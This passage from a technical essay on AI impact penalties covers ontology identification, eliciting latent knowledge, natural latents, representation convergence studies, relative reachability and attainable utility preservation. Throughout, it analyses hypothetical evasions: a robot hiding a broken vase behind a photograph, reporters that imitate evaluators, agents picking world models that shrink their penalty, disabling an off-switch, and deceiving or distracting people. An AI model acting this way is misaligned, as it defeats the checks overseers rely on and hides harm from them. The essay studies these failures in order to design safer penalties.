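Even then, the AI may have to decide cases that the old concept never covered. In Arbital's account of the ontology identification problem, the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons and discovers carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. Its old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds. The question becomes a moral one if the concept is "person" and the new case is a chimpanzee, which has some of the mental abilities we associate with people but lacks others. Restating a penalty on harm to people in terms of brain structure would determine how much an AI is allowed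 to harm chimpanzees, perhaps without anyone noticing.

In a discussion under *implications of automated ontology identification*, people disagreed about whether such questions have correct answers. One side argued that without a true boundary between, say, diamonds and other things, nobody could guarantee that a translation is safe. The other replied that assuming such a boundary means assuming that somebody has already completed our intuitions for every case, which is most of the problem. An impact penalty may not need an answer for every case, because if the AI stays away from doubtful cases, the translation only has to be right about the clear ones.

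To find clear cases automatically, Arbital suggests describing a thing by its structure, such as a carbon atom bound to four others in a tetrahedron. After every change of model, the AI would search the new model for whatever fits that description. This requires models that a program can read, and designers who can guess how a new model would represent carbon.

A practical AI would describe the world at several levels at once, in terms of wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. If most changes to its model left the level of wings and vases alone, a penalty at that level would usually need no translation. However, according to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of such models.

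### A translator that reports what people would believe

If the AI's model is a large neural network, designers could train another part of the network to do the translation by answering questions such as "is the vase intact?", and base the penalty on its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this can go wrong, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer people's questions.

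People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the predictor may represent the theft to forecast the video correctly. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

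The difference is critical for an impact penalty because a penalty that relies on a human simulator would reward hiding damage, even though it would have passed every test the designers could check. A robot that breaks a vase and props a photograph of the intact vase in front of the camera would get no penalty, while one that leaves the pieces on the floor would get the full penalty.

Designers might prefer simple reporters in order to favour the direct translator, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues replied that the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model moves further from ours, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. Suppose the simulator needs a million parameters, and the translator needs 200,000 for each level between the AI's concepts and ours. The translator is simpler than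 the simulator at two levels, where it needs 400,000 parameters, but more complex at six, where it needs 1.2 million. A penalty that relied on simplicity could therefore work for years and then fail because the AI had begun to describe the world in finer detail.

They examined several other remedies and found a possible failure for each:

- Designers could prefer fast reporters, since a translator can reuse the predictor's work. This was among the more promising ideas, but imitating a person may be quick enough on the questions used in training.
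- They could prefer reporters that rely on early steps of the predictor's calculation, before it has worked out the video. But once a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor can know what people will believe before it knows whether the thief will take the diamond.
- They could check the reporter's answers for consistency across many similar cases. But a dishonest reporter might learn to give answers that look consistent.

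Christiano and colleagues chose these worst cases because they wanted a method that works whatever the AI learns. They thought a clean break like the one from atoms to quarks was unlikely, and worried more about messy models with parts that no human concept fits. They also restricted the problem to plain questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argued that honest answers to these might be enough. Many impact penalties would need this kind of answer.

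*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that good behaviour in training is not enough to ensure honesty. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. The proof covers training methods that do not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the method may still produce an imitator. The proof does not rule out methods that favour some optimal agents over others, for instance because they examine the agent's internal workings.

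Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables. An imitator can therefore arise even when nothing needs translating, and a change of ontology adds a further difficulty. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then compares it with the single probability the model gives when asked. For the best models, that probability recovers more than 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the other responses. For weak models, it recovers much less. This is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that capable models are consistent, but a reporter that consistently imitated people would also pass this test.

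*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome the limits of human evaluators by training a language model under many descriptions of oversight quality, then prompting the deployed model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The method depends on the model generalizing correctly from the evaluators it saw in training to one that nobody can provide.

### An incentive to choose a convenient model

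An agent that maximises u − μR has a stake in which translation is used, because it can gain by making R small. One way to do that is to describe the world so that its actions hardly count towards the penalty. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its world model to cheat the penalty. They compare such tampering to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward.

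In the vase room, a robot could benefit from such cheating. Let μ be 0.1, so that breaking the vase scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the detour scores 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Suppose another model predicts equally well but describes the vase as a quantity of ceramic, most of which is still there after the crash. If the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 5 to 1 under that model and the penalty for the detour stays the same, breaking the vase scores 0.9. If the robot chooses the model that would give it the highest score, it switches to the new one and breaks the vase.

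A robot that judges the switch to a new model by its present penalty keeps its old model and takes the detour, because it foresees that switching would lead it to break the vase, which it currently scores at 0.5. This is a good reason to have the agent evaluate changes to itself with its current penalty. But that covers only changes the agent decides on. If designers train the whole system to get a high score, training may favour whatever internal description keeps R low, even though nothing in the system chose it.

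It is safer for the AI to choose its model only by how well it predicts, and for a separate procedure to choose the translation without access to the resulting penalties. This separation matters because several translations may be possible, as when de Blanc's search settled on different maps from different starting values. The AI might still influence the evidence that the procedure uses. Arbital called for a proof that an AI has no motive to do so, and suggested that the AI treat the meaning of its goal as a historical fact, which its future actions cannot change.

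### Freezing the map, asking people or acting cautiously

Designers could freeze the old model and the procedure that finds the translation map, then repeat the search whenever the AI changes its model. Freezing the map itself would remove the temptation to adjust it, but a map from one model's states is undefined for the next model's. If designers translated only from each model to the one before, errors would build up. If each translation has a 99% chance of being right and errors never cancel, the chance that all of fifty translations are right is about 61%. Translating directly from the newest model to the original avoids this and reveals the splintering that small steps hide. The drawback is that the two models have less and less in common.

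Where the procedure finds several good translations, the AI could ask people which one they meant. Armstrong recommends using disagreement between translations to decide when to ask, because human answers are slow and expensive. But the AI has to know who to ask. Arbital points out that if its goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, an AI that now believes only in quantum fields may be unable to find any. A commenter there thought this unlikely, since whatever process taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. That seems right for an AI that learns such concepts from experience, but it gives less assurance that people's answers will be reliable, because they can compare translations only in cases they understand.

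The AI could also act cautiously until it has an answer, for example by using the largest penalty that any reasonable translation gives. In the factory, suppose the AI has to melt ten objects and can choose from four batches:

| Batch | Red objects | Cubes | Objects with palladium | Largest count | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eggs with vanadium | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Blue cubes with vanadium | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
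| Red cubes with vanadium | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary rubes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The largest count never understates the harm if one of the three translations is right. But it is the same for every batch, so it gives the AI no reason to spare the ordinary rubes, the only objects everyone agrees the penalty should protect. The average ranks the batches sensibly, but if colour was what mattered, it understates the harm of melting the red eggs by two-thirds. A designer could use the largest count to decide whether the AI may act without permission, and the average to choose among the plans that people allow.

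Caution works only if the AI considers a short list of candidate refactorings. If it considered every refactoring that matches the old penalty on old cases, some refactoring would give an enormous penalty to any new action, and the AI would do nothing new. And if every candidate is a human simulator, they will all score a hidden theft as harmless, so the AI will have no reason for caution.

Armstrong has also suggested that an AI should keep the world in situations where its translations agree. Taken literally, this would give the factory's AI a reason to stop anyone from making a red egg, just as an initial-state baseline gives an agent a reason to take the sushi away from the customer. The AI should therefore avoid creating ambiguous situations itself, but not stop people from creating them.

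## Variables that any adequate model must contain

Translating a penalty would be much easier if designers knew in advance that its variables would reappear in any good model the AI might adopt. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that some variables are guaranteed to reappear in this way. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who forecast the same observations but explain them with different latents. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. For an impact penalty, Alice can stand for the AI's old model and Bob for its new one.

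### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ be a photograph of a vase from the front and X₂ a photograph of it from behind. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible pair of photographs, but their latents Λ may differ.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch by looking at the first.

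A latent is redundant if each observable determines it without the other. There are then two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike, which we can read from almost any small patch of a picture of it.

A natural latent both mediates between two observables and is redundant across them. Mediation requires it to include everything the observables share, and redundancy rules out anything else. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since the observable X₁ always mediates and a constant is always redundant.

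### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

Given a value of Λ, the photographs are independent, so the readings f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both readings equal Λ′, so they are always equal to each other. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. If the front photograph still had an even chance of showing an intact or a broken vase, the two readings would differ half the time. So for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Λ′.

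If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines it, because hers is redundant and his mediates. Conversely, if she can be sure of this for every mediator Bob might use, her latent must be natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. It is therefore redundant, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in the names of their values.

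The guarantee relies on Alice's latent being redundant and Bob's latent mediating between the observables. A variable in an impact penalty therefore only needs to be redundant to be expressible in the new model. If it also mediates, it captures everything the observables share.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing one of the observables. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once we know Λ. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ is then at most

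ε_med + 2ε_red

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The two medians nearly always match, and after seeing the second batch, Carol has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first median, on average. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

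A rough calculation gives a similar redundancy error. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6% of the time, so the error is about 6% of one bit, or 0.06 bits.

The median is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent, because it carries only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the batches share. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too, but the median shows only that most flips were heads. The exact bias mediates perfectly but isn't redundant, because a batch of flips gives only an estimate of it. Rounding the bias makes it more redundant but a worse mediator.

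A similar argument limits the error in a penalty. Suppose the two readings of the vase disagree with probability δ. Then the back reading, used as a guess at the front one, is wrong with probability δ. The two readings are independent given Bob's latent, so the best guess from the latent does at least as well. Each forecast of the front reading that relies on this best guess is off by at most δ in total variation distance, and a penalty that compares two such forecasts is off by at most 2δ. If the photographs disagree 1% of the time, a penalty of 0.4 stays between 0.38 and 0.42.

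### Where natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observables, and the observables are independent once we know that value. Temperature nearly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Chaotic molecular motion removes other correlations between chunks that are far enough apart, so temperature also mediates between them.

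The two observables can be the same system at different times. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent in a Markov chain when one part of the state almost never changes over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. An example is the molecule from the discussion of closed macrostates, which moves quickly within a room but rarely passes into the next. Let X₁ be its position now and X₂ its position 1,000 steps later. The molecule has about a 0.1% chance of having changed rooms, so its later position reveals the starting room with an error of about 0.011 bits. Apart from the room, the two positions carry almost no information about each other. But if X₂ is a million steps later, the molecule has a 43% chance of being in the other room, so the error is 0.99 bits and the room is no longer a natural latent.

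Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two neighbouring towns, and the towns have the same weather 90% of the time. Their weather shares 0.53 bits of information, but no quantity except a constant can be determined from each town's weather alone. If Alice uses the first town's weather as her latent, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, and if she uses a constant, the mediation error is 0.53 bits.

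### The vase and the number of people alive

"The vase is intact" is redundant between the two photographs if any break shows from both sides. It isn't a mediator, because both photographs also show the vase's colour, its place on the shelf and the lighting. The natural latent over the photographs, if there is one, combines all of these with "intact". A penalty on "intact" needs only redundancy.

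A hairline crack that shows only from the front isn't redundant, so a new model could leave it out of the latent that links the photographs and treat it as noise in the front photograph. If the designers instead chose two photographs of the front, taken a minute apart, the crack would show in both and be redundant.

The number of people alive is a harder case. Suppose civil registers and food sales each give the world's population to within 1%, or about 80 million people. The population rounded to the nearest billion is then usually redundant, meaning that either source is enough to work it out, but the exact number isn't. A penalty on changes to the rounded number might miss a disaster that killed 300 million people.

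Designers could instead use a separate variable for each person. Whether someone is alive is usually clear from their phone, their bank account and what their neighbours know. It's much less clear for someone who lives alone in a forest, so the penalty would give the least protection to people with the fewest connections.

For each chosen pair of observables i, let Λᵢ be the natural latent, or the redundant part of it that matters, and let wᵢ be its weight. The penalty for an action a is then

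R(a) = Σ wᵢ D( P(Λᵢ | a), P(Λᵢ | baseline) )

where D is a distance between probability distributions. When the AI changes its model, it looks for a function gᵢ that calculates Λᵢ from the new latents. This is a translation map for a single variable, and the theorem guarantees that it exists. The conditions have to hold under every action the penalty scores, because an action can change how the photographs are related.

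If two models agree about the photographs, a penalty on what the front photograph shows is the same in both, even without the theorem. The theorem adds that the new model's latents also contain this information. Designers could find gᵢ from ordinary cases, in which the photographs are accurate, and then apply it to the AI's model of the vase when a plan involves tampering with the cameras. The theorem does not justify this second step, because a function that outputs what people would believe from the photographs also fits the ordinary cases.

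### How the conditions hold up as an AI improves

Describing the world in finer detail causes the least trouble. Sharper photographs still show whether the vase is intact, so whether it is intact remains a redundant variable, and any latent that mediates between the sharper photographs determines it. The old natural latent may stop mediating because sharper photographs share more detail, but the penalty doesn't require the old latent to mediate.

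Better prediction violates the assumption that Alice and Bob agree about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell already let them disagree about anything outside X₁ and X₂. The assumption can be relaxed further because the proof of the central theorem uses only one set of probabilities, which can be Bob's. The proof requires only that Bob expects the two readings to match and that his latent mediates. After learning about draughts, the robot changed its forecast for the vase, but it still expected photographs from the front and back to agree. "Intact" therefore carries over to the new model, and only the size of the penalty changes.

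A discovery can also show that two readings don't always match. On Earth, a spring scale and a balance with standard weights give the same figure for a bag of flour. On the Moon, the spring scale gives a sixth of the balance's figure. An AI that had only known Earth could have one redundant variable for both readings, which its new model would split into weight and mass. The theorem doesn't determine whether the penalty should track weight or mass.

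The requirement that Bob's latent mediates is harder to relax. If his latent leaves out something the photographs share, it may leave out whether the vase is intact. Designers could treat all the hidden variables in Bob's model as one latent, but even that might not mediate if the model predicts one photograph directly from the other.

Finer control is the most serious problem, because an agent can destroy the redundancy. If an agent heats one end of a tank of gas and cools the other, there is no longer a single temperature that can be read from every chunk of the gas. If a robot breaks the vase and props a picture of it in front of one camera, the two readings disagree and the penalty's variable is no longer defined. Designers could penalize disagreement between the readings, but the robot could then put a picture in front of each camera, and the readings would agree on the state of the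 pictures. An AI could also cut a town's communications before harming anyone there, so that no observable outside the town revealed the harm.

Designers could use more observables, especially ones that are hard to fake together, and count it as an impact when a link between them is lost. When there are many observables, Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining them into a few large groups, because the error bound grows with the number of observables. They would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. A thousand cameras could likewise form two groups, but then a robot that tampered with one camera would barely affect either group's reading.

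The designers still have to choose which variables to penalise changes in and how to weight them. The lighting, for example, is as redundant between the photographs as the state of the vase, and switching off a lamp changes both pictures.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem is part of a research programme that Wentworth began several years earlier. The programme's main idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that complicated systems have small summaries and that many different minds learn the same ones. Children can learn a word from a few examples, which is some evidence for the hypothesis because they must already have narrowed down what the word could mean.

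*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into the claims that most cognitive systems learn similar abstractions and that these abstractions are functions of redundant information. One of its examples is a rotating gear. Any small patch reveals how fast the whole gear is turning, but the motion of one atom reveals almost nothing about a distant atom.

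They agreed that abstractions were worth studying but found large gaps in the theory. One gap is that information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. The output of a one-way permutation determines its input, but nobody can feasibly work backwards. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine whether the vase is intact through a calculation that no computer could finish. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has this limitation too, since it shows that gᵢ exists but not that anyone can find or run it.

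Another gap is that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Chan and colleagues described two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Either particle's position reveals the sign they share, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in those variables the redundant information can vanish. Designers of an impact penalty would therefore have to specify the observables themselves, for example by naming particular cameras.

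Chan and colleagues also objected that some of the earlier theorems concern infinite distances, whereas most useful concepts apply over limited ones. The gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it works with finite observables and explicit errors. It still doesn't prove that minds learn natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that they do. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity for passing on information should tend to use it.

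None of the theorems Chan and colleagues examined showed that natural abstractions come in separate units. A gear's speed and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two. A penalty on such a sum would be as translatable as a penalty on temperature, but much harder to interpret.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with this problem of separate units. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the theory's goals and methods to those of natural latents. Demski's *condensation and relevance* contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces, so that answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

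Each latent in the theory belongs to a particular set of observables. In a house full of cameras, the time of day would belong to every photograph taken near a window, and "the vase is intact" only to photographs of the vase. According to Kirchner's summary in *elementary condensation* (2026), the main claim is that agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts.

Eisenstat (2026) gives an example with biased dice in *research directions in condensation*. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, each die contributes to many observations, and the latents are the dice's biases. In a good condensation, a latent's value can be inferred from any large enough share of the observations it belongs to. Eisenstat expects each latent in one condensation to match a single latent in another if both condensations are good enough and their latents belong to sufficiently different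 sets of observations.

The match is looser when large and small features blend into each other. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch, which is part of that overall shape. Eisenstat's mathematical example is a random walk, which two agents could summarise by its positions at different sets of times. Each latent in one summary then depends on a few latents in the other. A penalty could still be translated, but recovering an old variable would require combining several new ones. Eisenstat calls the dice example somewhat artificial and asks for more realistic ones.

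### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers have tested whether different neural networks learn similar concepts, though usually by measuring how similar their internal representations are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

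Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis was misleading. Common similarity scores rise when networks have more neurons per layer, and taking the best match among many pairs of layers raises them further. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between images and captions and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tested on 1,024 captioned images, the correction reduced the correlation between a measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a second measure, based on whether two models place the same items close together.

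*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between relations and distances. The researchers linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of connections and checked which connections the models shared. This large-scale measure ignored exact distances, and it tended to rise with model size. They then reduced the weight of a shared connection when its length differed between models. With a strict setting, where a 1% mismatch cut the weight by about 63%, only 5.5% of the agreement remained. For nearby items, the figure was 5.8%.

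These results favour penalising a change of category over penalising the distance something has moved in a network's internal space. A new model may still group intact vases together, but its distance between an intact vase and a broken one is likely to differ from the old model's.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model and a language model. The share was 13.5% when the neighbours were drawn from 1,024 items and 0.8% when they were drawn from 15 million. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a car of the same make for the language model. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. The vision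 and language models still agreed about broad categories, so "vase" is more likely to carry over between such models than "vase with a hairline crack".

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some used text descriptions and others used the positions of atoms. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more closely its representation resembled that of the best model. But when the structures were very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a variable will stay reliable when an AI considers an unfamiliar plan.

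Models can have similar representations but use them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the models' representations averaged 0.875 in the layers before the models showed signs of settling on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. A simple classifier trained on one model to recognise when its answers were correct also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy against 55% by chance. Yet removing the information the classifier used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Untrained models with random weights were more alike, at 0.864, than trained ones, at 0.612, so a high similarity score can reflect the networks' architecture rather than what they have learned.

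The tools for finding concepts add their own uncertainty. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% were the same across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carried most of the useful information. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they reflected groups of directions in the network that reappeared across runs. If a penalty were tied to one unstable feature, retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed could remove that feature, even though the AI's model had not changed.

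Most of these experiments used networks that process images, text or molecules. An impact penalty needs a model that predicts what actions will do, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored. One could test this directly by training two such models separately, finding a function for each that reads from the model whether the vase is intact, and checking whether the two functions still agree after actions that neither model saw in training.

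## Penalising lost options instead of changed states

All the penalties so far compare two descriptions of the world. Some researchers consider this the wrong comparison. In their view, breaking a vase matters because nobody can fill it with flowers, sell it or move it to another shelf any more. An impact penalty could measure such lost options directly, by comparing what an agent can still bring about after an action with what it could have brought about otherwise.

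### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues built a penalty of this kind from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If a plan takes N steps to get from state x to state y, the reachability of y from x is

reach(x; y) = max over plans of E[γᴺ]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, or exactly 1 if delays don't matter. Reachability is 1 when the agent is already in y, falls as the route gets longer, and is 0 when there is no route.

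The simplest penalty would be 1 − reach(s; b), where s is the state after the agent's action and b is the baseline state. This has the same value whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, because either makes b unreachable. Relative reachability avoids the tie by averaging the loss over every state y in the model:

R = (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(b; y) − reach(s; y), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states, and the maximum means that only losses count.

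Krakovna and colleagues worked through a case with two vases, which gives four states. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach two of them, the state with both vases intact and the state with only the second one broken, so R is 0.5 if γ is 1. By the same reasoning, breaking k vases gives 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, however many vases there are in total. Breaking ten vases therefore gives 0.999, compared with 0.5 for one, but breaking an eleventh adds only 0.0005.

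### Exact states never come back

In a physical room, an agent can't return to the same microstate, because the air never goes back to where it was. Suppose the robot's model records which half of the room each of 100 air molecules is in, and the air mixes completely between steps. The robot can control whether the vase breaks but not where the molecules go, and any given arrangement has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at each step. With γ = 0.99, the reachability of any exact state other than the present one is at most about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

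The simple penalty, 1 − reach(s; b), is then almost exactly 1, its maximum, for every action that disturbs the air. The relative reachability penalty shrinks instead. For breaking the only vase in the room, it falls from 0.5 to about 4 × 10⁻²⁹, because the states the robot gives up were already almost impossible to reach. A real room holds about 10²⁷ molecules, which makes the penalty effectively zero.

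Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version for large state spaces that gives the agent credit for reaching states similar to y. If δ(x, y) is a distance between states and sₜ is the state after t steps, the similarity-based reachability of y is

max over plans of Σ (1 − γ) γᵗ E[ e^(−δ(sₜ, y)) ], summed over the steps t

They proved that this equals exact reachability if δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others. If designers set δ to 0 for states in the same macrostate and to infinity for states in different macrostates, the formula measures the reachability of macrostates, and breaking the vase counts for about 0.5 again. Relative reachability therefore needs a coarse-graining, which designers must supply by choosing δ.

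### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best discounted score the agent could get on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action a is

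R = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), with both sums over the goals i

Relative reachability is close to a special case of Turner and colleagues' measure, with one goal for each state and a penalty only for decreases in the agent's ability to achieve those goals. Turner and colleagues also penalised increases. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps options it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty only for decreases would not discourage it from doing so.

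Suppose the robot in the vase room has three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, moving the box to the far wall and lighting the lamp. Each goal scores 1 if the robot can achieve it and 0 if it can't. Breaking the vase reduces one of the three scores to 0, so R is 0.33. The detour leaves all three at 1, so R is 0. R is still 0 after the robot learns about air molecules, because displaced air doesn't stop it from achieving any of these goals. In effect, the goals define macrostates. Two states are in the same macrostate if the robot can do equally well on every goal from either one.

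### Turner's case against measuring states

Alexander Turner explained his reasons for this approach in an online essay, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He thought he should have asked why people find an event important, instead of how different two world states are. Losing your keys, failing a crucial exam or going blind hardly changes the objects in the world, but it matters a lot to you. Some physical difference is necessary for an impact, but usually isn't sufficient.

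A commenter on the essay gave an example of the reverse. The owner of a pile of money on the Moon can't spend it. Moving the money to Alpha Centauri takes it about 40 trillion kilometres further away but doesn't change what the owner can buy.

Turner therefore defined impact as a change in an agent's ability to achieve its goals. People's ability is the one that matters, but an AI would need to know a lot about human values to calculate it, so his penalty uses the AI's own ability as a stand-in. An AI that seizes resources or destroys things usually changes what it could achieve itself, so the penalty should discourage both.

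He also argued that such a measure needs no particular ontology. A goal can assign scores directly to sequences of actions and observations, such as camera readings. The AI needs a model that forecasts those readings, but nobody has to define a vase or an atom in it. If the AI replaces atoms with quarks in its model, the goals still refer to the same camera readings, so the measure would not lose its reference as other penalties do.

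This advantage lasts only while the AI has the same sensors. A sharper camera produces readings that the old goals may not cover. Another weakness is that an AI can achieve goals about observations by controlling what its camera shows. Turner described an AI that builds a device to display whatever each auxiliary goal requires. Its attainable utilities then stay the same, whatever it does to the rest of the world.

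### Air molecules or power

Krakovna doubted that this would work with randomly chosen goals. She expected such goals mostly to reward particular arrangements of air molecules, because those arrangements far outnumber the things people care about. She made an exception for one simple goal, staying switched on, because it isn't random. She also thought penalising lost options could cope with chaos if designers chose the goals well. Breaking a vase makes a goal about vases harder to achieve, even if every possible future has different weather.

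Turner replied that his version for the real world did not score states at all, and that the positions of air molecules alone would not change the AI's behaviour. In his view, the content of the goals hardly matters, because power helps with almost all of them. An AI with more money, energy or computing power can do better on almost any goal, and an AI that has been switched off can't achieve any. A large gain or loss of power should therefore change how well the AI can achieve even meaningless goals.

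John Wentworth raised another difficulty in a comment on Turner's essay. People's utility depends on variables in their own world models, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. An AI could preserve this person's ability to believe the ghosts are happy, but then deceiving the person would work as well as anything else. It could instead try to preserve the happiness of the ghosts themselves, but nobody can say what that would involve.

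A reply added the example of a driver who is about to notice a cliff ahead. Noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI that protects that estimate has a reason to distract them. Turner agreed that the definition was not ready to be an AI's explicit objective. He hoped his penalty would avoid the problem by discouraging the AI from taking power away from people, without requiring it to work out what they value.

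### The dispute in numbers

A small calculation helps to test Turner's reply. Suppose a robot can choose any of n end states, and each random goal gives every end state an independent score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The chance that all n scores are below x is xⁿ, from which it follows that the best available score averages n/(n + 1). If an action halves the number of end states, the average best score falls by

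n/(n + 1) − (n/2)/(n/2 + 1) = n / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

This is 0.167 when n is 2, about 0.001 when n is 1,000 and about one in a million when n is a million. With 1,000 end states, most goals have at least one that scores close to 1, and the best of 500 would score nearly as high.

Turner is right that this penalty responds mainly to how many options the agent has. With 1,000 end states, the penalty is 0.999 for being switched off and 0.5 for being left with a single option. But the penalty is much less sensitive to what the options are. If an action replaces all 1,000 end states with 1,000 different ones, the best score changes by about 0.001 on average, the same as for losing half of them. An AI could therefore exchange every future with people in it for an equal number without people, and its penalty would be about the same as for losing half its options.

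The next table applies the calculation to a robot that can leave a vase intact or break it. In the finer model, each outcome consists of 10,000 microstates. The entries are the average loss in attainable score from breaking the vase, before scaling and without discounting.

| Robot's model and control | Random goals | One goal per end state | The goal "vase intact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two end states | 0.167 | 0.5 | 1 |
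| 20,000 end states, and chance picks the microstate | 0.0016 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 20,000 end states, and the robot picks the microstate | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle row supports Krakovna. The robot chooses only between intact and broken, so the expected score for each choice is the average of 10,000 random numbers. Both averages are close to 0.5, so losing either choice hardly matters. Nearly all the variation in the goals comes from details that the robot can't control.

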